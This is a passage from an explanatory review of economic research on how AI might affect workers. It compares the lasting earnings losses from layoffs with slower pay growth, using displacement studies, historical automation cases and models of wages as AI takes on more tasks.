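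Time out of work explains only a small part of these totals. The first-year loss was about 16% of the total both in growing economies (25% of a year's earnings, out of an average total of 1.6 years' earnings) and in recessions (39%, out of 2.5 years' earnings). The rest came later, when most of the men had found work. Some lost jobs again, but the typical man lost about as much as the average, so the losses did not come from a few people who never worked again. Davis and von Wachter conclude that most of the loss reflects lower pay rates or shorter hours. Christopher Huckfeldt's *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* notes that displaced workers' hours recover quickly, which suggests that lower hourly pay is the main cause.

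Employers may choose to lay off people whose earnings would have lagged anyway, but the underlying research found similar losses when it compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms. The choice of comparison group affects the estimates more. Davis and von Wachter compared displaced men with men who stayed at their firms for at least two more years, and adding people who quit or lost jobs in smaller layoffs to the comparison group shrinks the estimated losses by about a quarter. The researchers also had to extrapolate many of the losses beyond the tenth year.

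These figures apply to established workers in large layoffs. Davis and von Wachter point out that many job losses, perhaps most, cause little financial hardship. US employers laid off about 7% of their workers every quarter between 1990 and 2011, and many of those people soon found similar work.

### Why the next job pays less

New skill requirements account for a large part of the lasting loss. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) used nearly all US online job ads to measure how much each occupation's skill requirements had changed. It estimates that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss.

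Suppose an accounting clerk has used the same software for 15 years. Her employer is happy with her work, but the firm closes. Other firms now want clerks who can also analyse data. She can't, so she takes a job in a shop, where her old skills are still useful but pay less. In a summary of their research, Braxton and Taska report that earnings fall more after job loss in the occupations technology has changed most, mainly because of workers like her who leave those occupations.

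The 45% covers all job losses, including those that technology did not cause. An office worker who loses a job for reasons unrelated to AI could therefore lose more because of AI if other employers now require skills with AI tools. If AI instead reduces the expertise a job requires, displaced workers would find it easier to return to their old occupation, though probably at lower pay.

### Workers at firms that automate

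The costs look different when a study covers everyone at a firm that automates, not only the people who lose their jobs. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) found that Dutch workers lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings over the five years after their employer automated. The 2020 draft put the loss at 10% and describes the method and results in more detail.

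Dutch firms report what they spend on outside automation services, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The researchers looked for years in which a firm spent at least three times its usual share of costs on these services. They compared employees who had already worked at the firm for at least three years with similar employees of firms that automated at least five years later. Firms that automate often grow faster than those that don't, so firms that automated later are a fairer comparison than firms that didn't automate.

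In the year a firm automated, its workers' annual earnings fell 1% behind those of workers at other firms, and the gap grew to 3% by the fifth year. By then, 12.5% of the remaining employees were leaving each year, compared with 8.8% at the other firms. The total loss averaged about €4,000 per worker. That average includes people who stayed and lost little or nothing, so those who lost their jobs must have lost much more.

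Bessen and colleagues attribute the loss to time out of work, because they found no clear fall in daily pay among people with jobs. But workers spent only about 13 more days without work over the five years, which is 3.6% of a calendar year or 5% of a working year. That would explain between a third and a half of a 10% loss. Some of the rest may come from falls in daily pay too small for the study to detect.

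Even so, the Dutch workers did not suffer the large, lasting pay cuts that usually follow mass layoffs, including those in the Netherlands. This may be partly because they left gradually and did not all look for work at once. If firms adopt AI in the same gradual way, the American figures for mass layoffs could overstate what each lost job costs. But the Dutch study followed people for only five years, and the annual loss was still growing at the end.

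Recent hires lost nothing on average, perhaps because firms had recruited them with the new technology in mind. Workers also lost nothing when firms made large investments in computers. An AI system that handles customers' questions is probably more like the automation in this study than like new office computers, but an AI assistant for existing staff may not be.

### Earnings after new technology arrives

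Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied a much wider range of technologies in *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023). They compared the text of breakthrough patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks. They treated patents that resembled an occupation's routine tasks as labour-saving, and those that resembled its other tasks as labour-augmenting, meaning that they help people work. They then tracked American workers' earnings between 1978 and 2016, even if the workers changed employer or occupation.

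Workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to labour-saving technology earned 2.2% to 2.9% less over the next five years than those at the median. Losses were similar for white-collar and blue-collar workers, and for people with and without degrees.

In data on whole occupations, by contrast, the same difference in exposure lowered employment by 2.7% to 3.9% over ten years but average earnings by only 0.7% to 1.7%. These figures don't show that workers lost mainly through employment, because changes in who works in an occupation can mask pay losses in the averages. The averages also leave out anyone who has left the occupation.

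Kogan and colleagues estimate that job loss accounts for about half of the workers' average earnings loss. Higher exposure made job loss 1.1 percentage points more likely, compared with a usual rate of about 17% over five years. People who lost their jobs earned about 60% less over those years than before. The researchers could not observe layoffs directly, so they counted a job loss whenever someone changed employer and had an earnings change among the worst fifth that year. This definition guarantees large losses among the people it counts, and it could include some who chose to move.

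Technology that helped people work raised an occupation's wage bill by about 9% over ten years, mostly through new jobs, but existing workers earned 1% to 1.7% less over five years. The loss was 4.6% for the best-paid 5% in each occupation and industry, and it was concentrated in white-collar work. New entrants earned 2.4% to 4.1% more than similar existing workers had. Existing workers probably earned less because their experience with the old technology lost value. AI could reduce a senior analyst's earnings in the same way, even while employers hire more analysts.

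These estimates exclude the wider benefits of new technology. Kogan and colleagues found that earnings rose for other workers in industries with more innovation, and this gain could offset the direct loss for some exposed workers.

### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

The automation of telephone exchanges shows how differently existing workers and newcomers can fare. Until the 1910s, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, then the largest US employer, replaced most local operators with mechanical switches in exchanges serving over half of the country's telephone network. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) measured the effects using differences in when cities made the change.

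The number of female telephone operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city changed over to mechanical switching. The job had made up only about 2% of employment in this group, but because turnover was high, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that as many as 10% to 15% of the women in some age groups may have lost a chance to start work as operators.

The researchers used family trees to track existing operators across census records, since many women changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators in cities that had automated were less likely to have a job than similar operators elsewhere, and those who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older women were especially likely to have stopped working.

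Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have jobs as earlier generations. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs, which paid about as well, or restaurant jobs, which paid less. Wages in these local labour markets do not seem to have fallen much, although data from the period are limited. Much of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

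AI may leave newcomers with fewer alternatives than automatic telephone switching did, because AI can also do part of a typist's or secretary's work. Even when switching replaced operators, the recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when other employers had less need for young women's work.

### People who never get the job

Automation often removes entry-level jobs, which give young adults a way into work. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) warn in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* that losing these jobs could also reduce people's chances of moving up later. No one has yet followed the people shut out of AI-exposed jobs long enough to measure this. The closest evidence comes from people who started their careers in recessions.

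Von Wachter's (2020) review, *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults*, found that people who enter a weak labour market start with large losses in earnings, wages and time worked, which tend to fade after 10 to 15 years. They also work in different occupations and for different kinds of employer.

Philip Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Andrew Heisz measured the loss for Canadian men in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012). When unemployment was five percentage points higher, new graduates earned about 9% less at first. The gap halved within five years and closed after about ten, largely because graduates moved to better-paying employers. If the gap shrinks steadily from 9% to zero over ten years, it costs about 0.4 years of starting earnings. This average includes graduates who got the job they wanted, so those who missed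 out lost more.

Employers start hiring again after a recession. If AI permanently reduces the number of junior jobs, graduates may not catch up in the same way. But AI has so far reduced hiring mainly in exposed occupations, whereas recessions affect nearly all employers, so graduates may find it easier to start in another occupation.

The comparison between lost jobs and lower pay depends heavily on what young workers who miss out on these jobs earn elsewhere. In the earlier example based on the ADP payroll data, an occupation had 19 fewer young workers on $60,000, which reduced its wage bill by about the same amount as a 1.4% pay shortfall for 900 older workers on $90,000. But if those 19 people find other jobs that pay 20% less, they lose a total of $228,000 a year, not $1.14 million. The older workers would lose the same amount if their pay were only about 0.3% lower. But the cost of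 missed openings would grow over time if each new group of graduates also misses out before earlier ones have caught up.

### How many layoffs equal a 5% pay shortfall?

The estimates for displaced workers make it possible to compare layoffs with slower pay growth directly. Suppose AI leaves a worker's pay 5% lower than it would have been for ten years. With later losses discounted at 5% a year, the cost is:

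0.05 × (1 / 1.05 + 1 / 1.05² + … + 1 / 1.05¹⁰) = 0.05 × 7.72 = 0.39 years of earnings

Across 1,000 workers with the same salary, the total is 386 years of earnings. If each displaced worker loses 1.4 years, it would take about 276 layoffs to cost as much:

386 / 1.4 = 276

The next table repeats the calculation for other pay shortfalls and costs of job loss. Each entry is the number of layoffs per 1,000 workers that would cost as much as the pay shortfall.

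| Pay shortfall for all 1,000 | 1.06 years lost per layoff (unemployment below 5%) | 1.4 years lost | 2.8 years lost (unemployment above 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for 10 years | 73 | 55 | 28 |
| 2% for 10 years | 146 | 110 | 55 |
| 5% for 3 years | 128 | 97 | 49 |
| 5% for 10 years | 364 | 276 | 138 |
| 5% for 20 years | 588 | 445 | 223 |

Davis and von Wachter counted the first year's loss in full, while this calculation discounts it by a year. Counting it in full in both would raise every figure by 5%, so 276 would become 290. The choice of comparison group matters more. If layoffs cost a quarter less than Davis and von Wachter estimate, 276 becomes 368.

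The column for unemployment below 5% may understate what a layoff cost a US worker in November 2026, even though unemployment was 4.0%. Unemployment was low partly because few people were losing their jobs, and hiring was also weak. Someone laid off in such a market could take longer to find a good job than is usual when unemployment is this low.

The comparison depends mostly on how large the pay shortfall is and how long it lasts. Azar and colleagues found a shortfall close to 5% in federal data, but the ADP records suggest a smaller one. Even a 1% shortfall lasting ten years would cost 1,000 workers as much in total as displacing 55 of them. There is little sign of layoffs on that scale so far, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment has fallen behind mainly because employers are hiring less. It is also too soon to know whether any pay shortfall will last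 ten years.

The calculation also treats job loss and lower pay as separate, although most of the 1.4 years comes from lower earnings in later jobs.

### Why equal losses can do unequal harm

A loss usually hurts more when fewer people bear it. If 1,000 people each lose 5% of their income, most can cope by saving less or postponing purchases. If 100 people each lose half, the total is the same, but some of them may not be able to pay their rent or mortgage. Economists often represent this by assuming that each further dollar lost hurts more than the last. One common version measures the harm from a loss as:

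harm = log(income before / income after)

By this measure, a 5% loss for each of 1,000 people does 51 units of harm (0.051 per person), while a 50% loss for each of 100 people does 69 units (0.693 per person). Concentrating the loss therefore makes it about 35% more harmful, and the difference would be larger if people disliked big losses more than this formula assumes. Kogan and colleagues make the same point about their own averages, which could reflect a small loss for everyone or large losses for a few.

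Unemployment benefits slightly narrow the gap between the cost of job loss and the cost of slower pay growth, because only people who lose their jobs receive them. But benefits end long before the loss of earnings does. In the Dutch study, they replaced only about 15% of lost earnings, and Davis and von Wachter cite research showing that even Germany's generous unemployment insurance covered only a modest share.

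Job loss can also damage health. Davis and von Wachter report that among men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, death rates at first rose by as much as 100% and stayed above those of similar workers for 20 years. If the difference lasted until they died, it would shorten their lives by 1 to 1.5 years. Pennsylvania's slump was unusually severe, so the effects should be smaller in most places and periods. But researchers have also found higher death rates after job loss in Sweden and Norway, which have universal health care and generous benefits.

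Displaced workers have less stable jobs and earnings for up to ten years. A lawyer or manager who can find only routine office work loses income and also professional standing, which estimates of lost earnings don't include. Children do worse at school after a parent loses a job, and sons whose fathers' earnings fall permanently tend to earn less as adults.

Slower pay growth can also cause hardship, especially for people with little left after rent and food. A 5% shortfall in pay matters more to a customer service representative on $40,000 than to a lawyer on $200,000. Layoffs also affect people who keep their jobs. Davis and von Wachter found in US opinion surveys that workers' fears of losing their jobs or having their pay cut rise quickly when the labour market weakens, and they consider this anxiety a significant harm in itself.

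## What economic models predict for pay as AI does more of the work

Past technologies took over only part of people's work, so they are a limited guide to AI that could do most or all of it. Economists use models to study that case, but *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that forecasts of AI's effect on employment range from negligible to catastrophic. In three recent models, pay can fall for many workers before AI can do everything. All three assume that pay adjusts until everyone has work, so none predicts unemployment.

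### Automation against investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task people can. The model divides all work into small tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do those below a level of difficulty that rises over time. Production needs every task, so a shortage of one limits what the others can produce. The model assumes a fixed number of workers with the same skills, and that pay adjusts until all of them have work.

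In these models, automation has a productivity effect, which raises pay, and a displacement effect, which lowers it and gets stronger as fewer tasks remain for people. Investment in machines and computers (capital) helps workers by making human work relatively scarce. Pay therefore depends on whether capital builds up as fast as automation spreads.

The table uses Korinek and Suh's formulas and starting values, in which machines do 61% of tasks at first. Capital, output and pay all start at 100.

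| Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 100 | 119 | 83 |
| 70% | 120 | 131 | 100 |
| 82% | 100 | 131 | 36 |

If machines become able to do 70% of tasks and nobody invests, pay falls by 17% even though output rises by 19%. Keeping pay level would take about 20% more capital. Once machines can do 82% of tasks, so few tasks require a person that people start to compete with machines for the tasks machines can do. An hour of work then earns no more than the machine time that could replace it, and pay is 64% below its starting level.

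Korinek and Suh simulated four paths for automation. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, pay keeps rising and output grows by about 2% a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, pay rises slightly and then collapses before machines can do the last tasks. If they can do everything within five years, pay collapses after about three. On the fourth path, AI quickly takes over many tasks, perhaps most office work, but some tasks always remain for people. Pay collapses at first, then starts to grow again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. The exact timing depends on the settings chosen for the simulations.

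Capital is equally important in a model of the European Union. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) found that automation raises wages if firms can rent as much capital as they want at a constant world price, and lowers them if the amount of capital cannot grow.

### The cost of computing as a ceiling on pay

Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model with Acemoglu and now also advises Anthropic on economics, makes stronger assumptions in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He also assumes that each task needs some computing, however good the software gets, and that markets are competitive, so workers and owners of computers earn what they add to output.

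Under these assumptions, computing costs limit what anyone can earn:

highest possible hourly pay = computing needed for an hour's output × price of computing

Suppose an analyst earns $40 an hour, and the computing needed to produce the same output costs $96. The employer keeps the analyst, and the cost of computing doesn't limit the analyst's pay. Once that cost drops to $12, no employer will pay a person more than $12 for the same output. If the cost halves again, the limit falls to $6. An analyst who works twice as fast could earn up to $24 an hour when the computing costs $12, and up to $12 an hour when it costs $6.

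The analyst may not accept $12. If another job that AI cannot yet do as cheaply pays $18, the analyst will take it and earn 55% less than before.

In Restrepo's model, the ceiling on pay stays above zero because computing power has other valuable uses, so a person whose work saves some of it is still worth paying. But output grows with computing power while pay does not, so labour's share of output tends towards zero in the long run. For example, if US workers' total pay stayed the same while output grew tenfold, their share would fall from about 53% to 5.3%.

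Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than they would have without AI. If they did, some of them could set up a separate zone, work as people did before AI and produce more. The argument holds only if human skill and computing are the only scarce resources, and some individuals could still earn less.

The comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds. As Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in their *Discussion* of the paper, Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from partial automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers earn exactly as much with full automation as with no machines at all (36 in the table in both cases). Workers could therefore be no worse off than in a world without machines and still lose almost two thirds of their present pay.

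Whether total pay falls during the transition depends on what limits AI. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over work gradually and total pay rises throughout, although pay for people with a particular skill can fall for a time. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better software, pay can drop suddenly, and it always does for people once AI can do the last of their tasks that had required a person.

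### Crowding into physical work

Many jobs require someone to be physically present, which limits how far AI alone can replace people. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), by neuroscientist Konrad Kording and labour economist Ioana Marinescu, presents a model based on this limit. It divides the economy into intelligence work, which people can do remotely, and physical work, which includes surgery and classroom teaching. In the model, AI replaces people only in intelligence work. The model also assumes that the economy needs both kinds of work, that all workers have the same skills, and that anyone can switch freely between the two kinds.

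In the main simulation, AI takes over a growing share of intelligence tasks while the amounts of AI and physical equipment stay the same. Pay first rises because the economy produces more. It later falls as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs and have to share the same buildings, vehicles and tools. With the paper's main settings, small changes follow this rule:

% change in pay = 1.67 × (% change in output − % change in number of physical workers)

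Suppose automation raises the share of workers in physical jobs from 30% to 31%, an increase of 3.3%. If output rises by 5%, pay rises by about 2.8%. If output rises by 2%, pay falls by about 2.2%.

The predicted rise and fall in pay depends on the model's assumptions. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the settings because they produce that pattern, and when they gave physical work a larger weight in the economy, pay never fell. The pattern also depends on holding the amount of AI constant. When they let it double every six months or every two years, pay rose during automation and eventually levelled off. With AI growing, pay fell only when they combined the slower growth with an assumption that virtual products can easily replace physical goods and in-person services.

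The model is more useful for identifying a warning sign. In the model, automation can lower pay only if it pushes a larger share of workers into physical jobs. Kording and Marinescu infer from Hampole and colleagues' study of US firms, which ended in 2023, that this had not happened. It may be happening now, since later figures from the Burning Glass Institute show that white-collar employment fell while other employment grew. But white-collar work and intelligence work are not the same, and AI may not have caused the shift.

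### Why nobody is unemployed in these models

All three models fix the number of workers and let pay fall as far as necessary to employ them. Bastani and colleagues make the same assumption and explain that displacement therefore means tasks moving to machines, not fewer people working. The models can show how far pay might fall, but they are not evidence that AI will harm workers through lower pay rather than lost jobs, because they assume that all workers stay employed.

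Suppose 1,000 people earn $20 an hour, and AI cuts what employers will spend on them from $20,000 an hour to $12,000. The table shows how the outcome changes without full employment.

| Assumption | Hourly pay | Employed | Counted as unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay can fall and everyone keeps working | $12 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The minimum wage is $15 | $15 | 800 | 200 |
| Employers cannot cut pay | $20 | 600 | 400 |
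| 200 people stop looking because they will not work for $15 or less | $15 | 800 | 0 |

The wage bill is $12,000 an hour in every case. Pay and the number of jobs end up the same whether a minimum wage applies or workers leave the labour force, but only the minimum wage raises the unemployment rate. Few white-collar workers earn close to the minimum wage, so employers' reluctance to cut salaries matters more for them.

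When pay cannot fall, more jobs can be lost as AI becomes a closer substitute for people. In the table, a $15 minimum wage eliminates only a fifth of the jobs, because employers still need people for part of the work. If AI could do the whole job for $12, employers would hire nobody at $15.

Falling pay can in turn slow automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes how displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and push pay down. This makes people cheaper relative to AI and discourages further layoffs. If pay falls close to the cost of AI, more people keep their jobs but have little to spend, so consumer demand collapses because of low pay rather than unemployment.

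Other economists do model unemployment. Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, identify two main ways technology can cause it. Employers may keep pay too high for everyone to find work, because higher pay motivates staff, or workers may need time to move to new jobs.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for vacancies and employers need time to fill a vacancy with either. When AI cost 70% of the human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. Layoffs accounted for about three fifths of the lost jobs and reduced hiring for the rest, although most of the people laid off found work again. When AI cost as much as a person, there were no layoffs, but unemployment rose by 9.2 points because employers hired fewer people. Unemployment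 rose less with cheaper AI because it let firms expand. These results are simulated rather than observed, but they show that a model that doesn't assume full employment can produce large job losses, even when the only cause is reduced hiring.

### Human service, bottlenecks and slow adoption

One objection to the ceiling on pay is that customers may want a person to do the work. Restrepo replies that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is always available, and doubts that many people would still insist on a human. Thompson and colleagues offer sport as a counterexample, because human struggle is much of what people pay to watch. No amount of computing can reproduce that, so the ceiling would not apply there.

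Korinek and Suh consider jobs that society might reserve for people, such as judge and priest. If there are enough of these jobs, pay can keep growing even when machines could do everything. But it may become hard to justify keeping human judges if AI proves much fairer. These jobs would also have to employ a large part of the workforce to protect pay generally, since displaced office workers would compete for them.

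A second argument for optimism is that AI will leave some essential tasks to people, which will become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. Restrepo replies that the more valuable such a task becomes, the more computing it is worth using to automate it. People might remain the only ones doing work that the economy can grow without, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, but their pay would stay below the ceiling. This reply depends on his assumption that AI can eventually do everything. If AI can never do some essential tasks, pay can rise indefinitely, as it does on Korinek and Suh's slowest path.

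Natural resources could also be a bottleneck, but they make the outlook for pay worse. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply that receives 10% of income, pay peaked after about ten years even on the slowest path. Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined income from work and scarce resources would rise in any case, but workers who own no such resources might not benefit.

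Adoption may also be slow. Thompson and colleagues argue that AI still costs far more than a person for many tasks, and that computer chips are improving more slowly than they used to. They cite an estimate that employing people will often remain cheaper for decades for tasks computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year. Office work may be different. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of using AI for a given task, such as writing text, has been halving about every six months. At that rate, the $96 cost of replacing an hour of the analyst's work would drop to $12 in 18 months.

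Restrepo's model allows for slow adoption because it separates what AI could do from what is worth the computing cost. But the faster the ceiling on pay falls, the more of the loss is likely to come from lost jobs, because employers seldom cut salaries.
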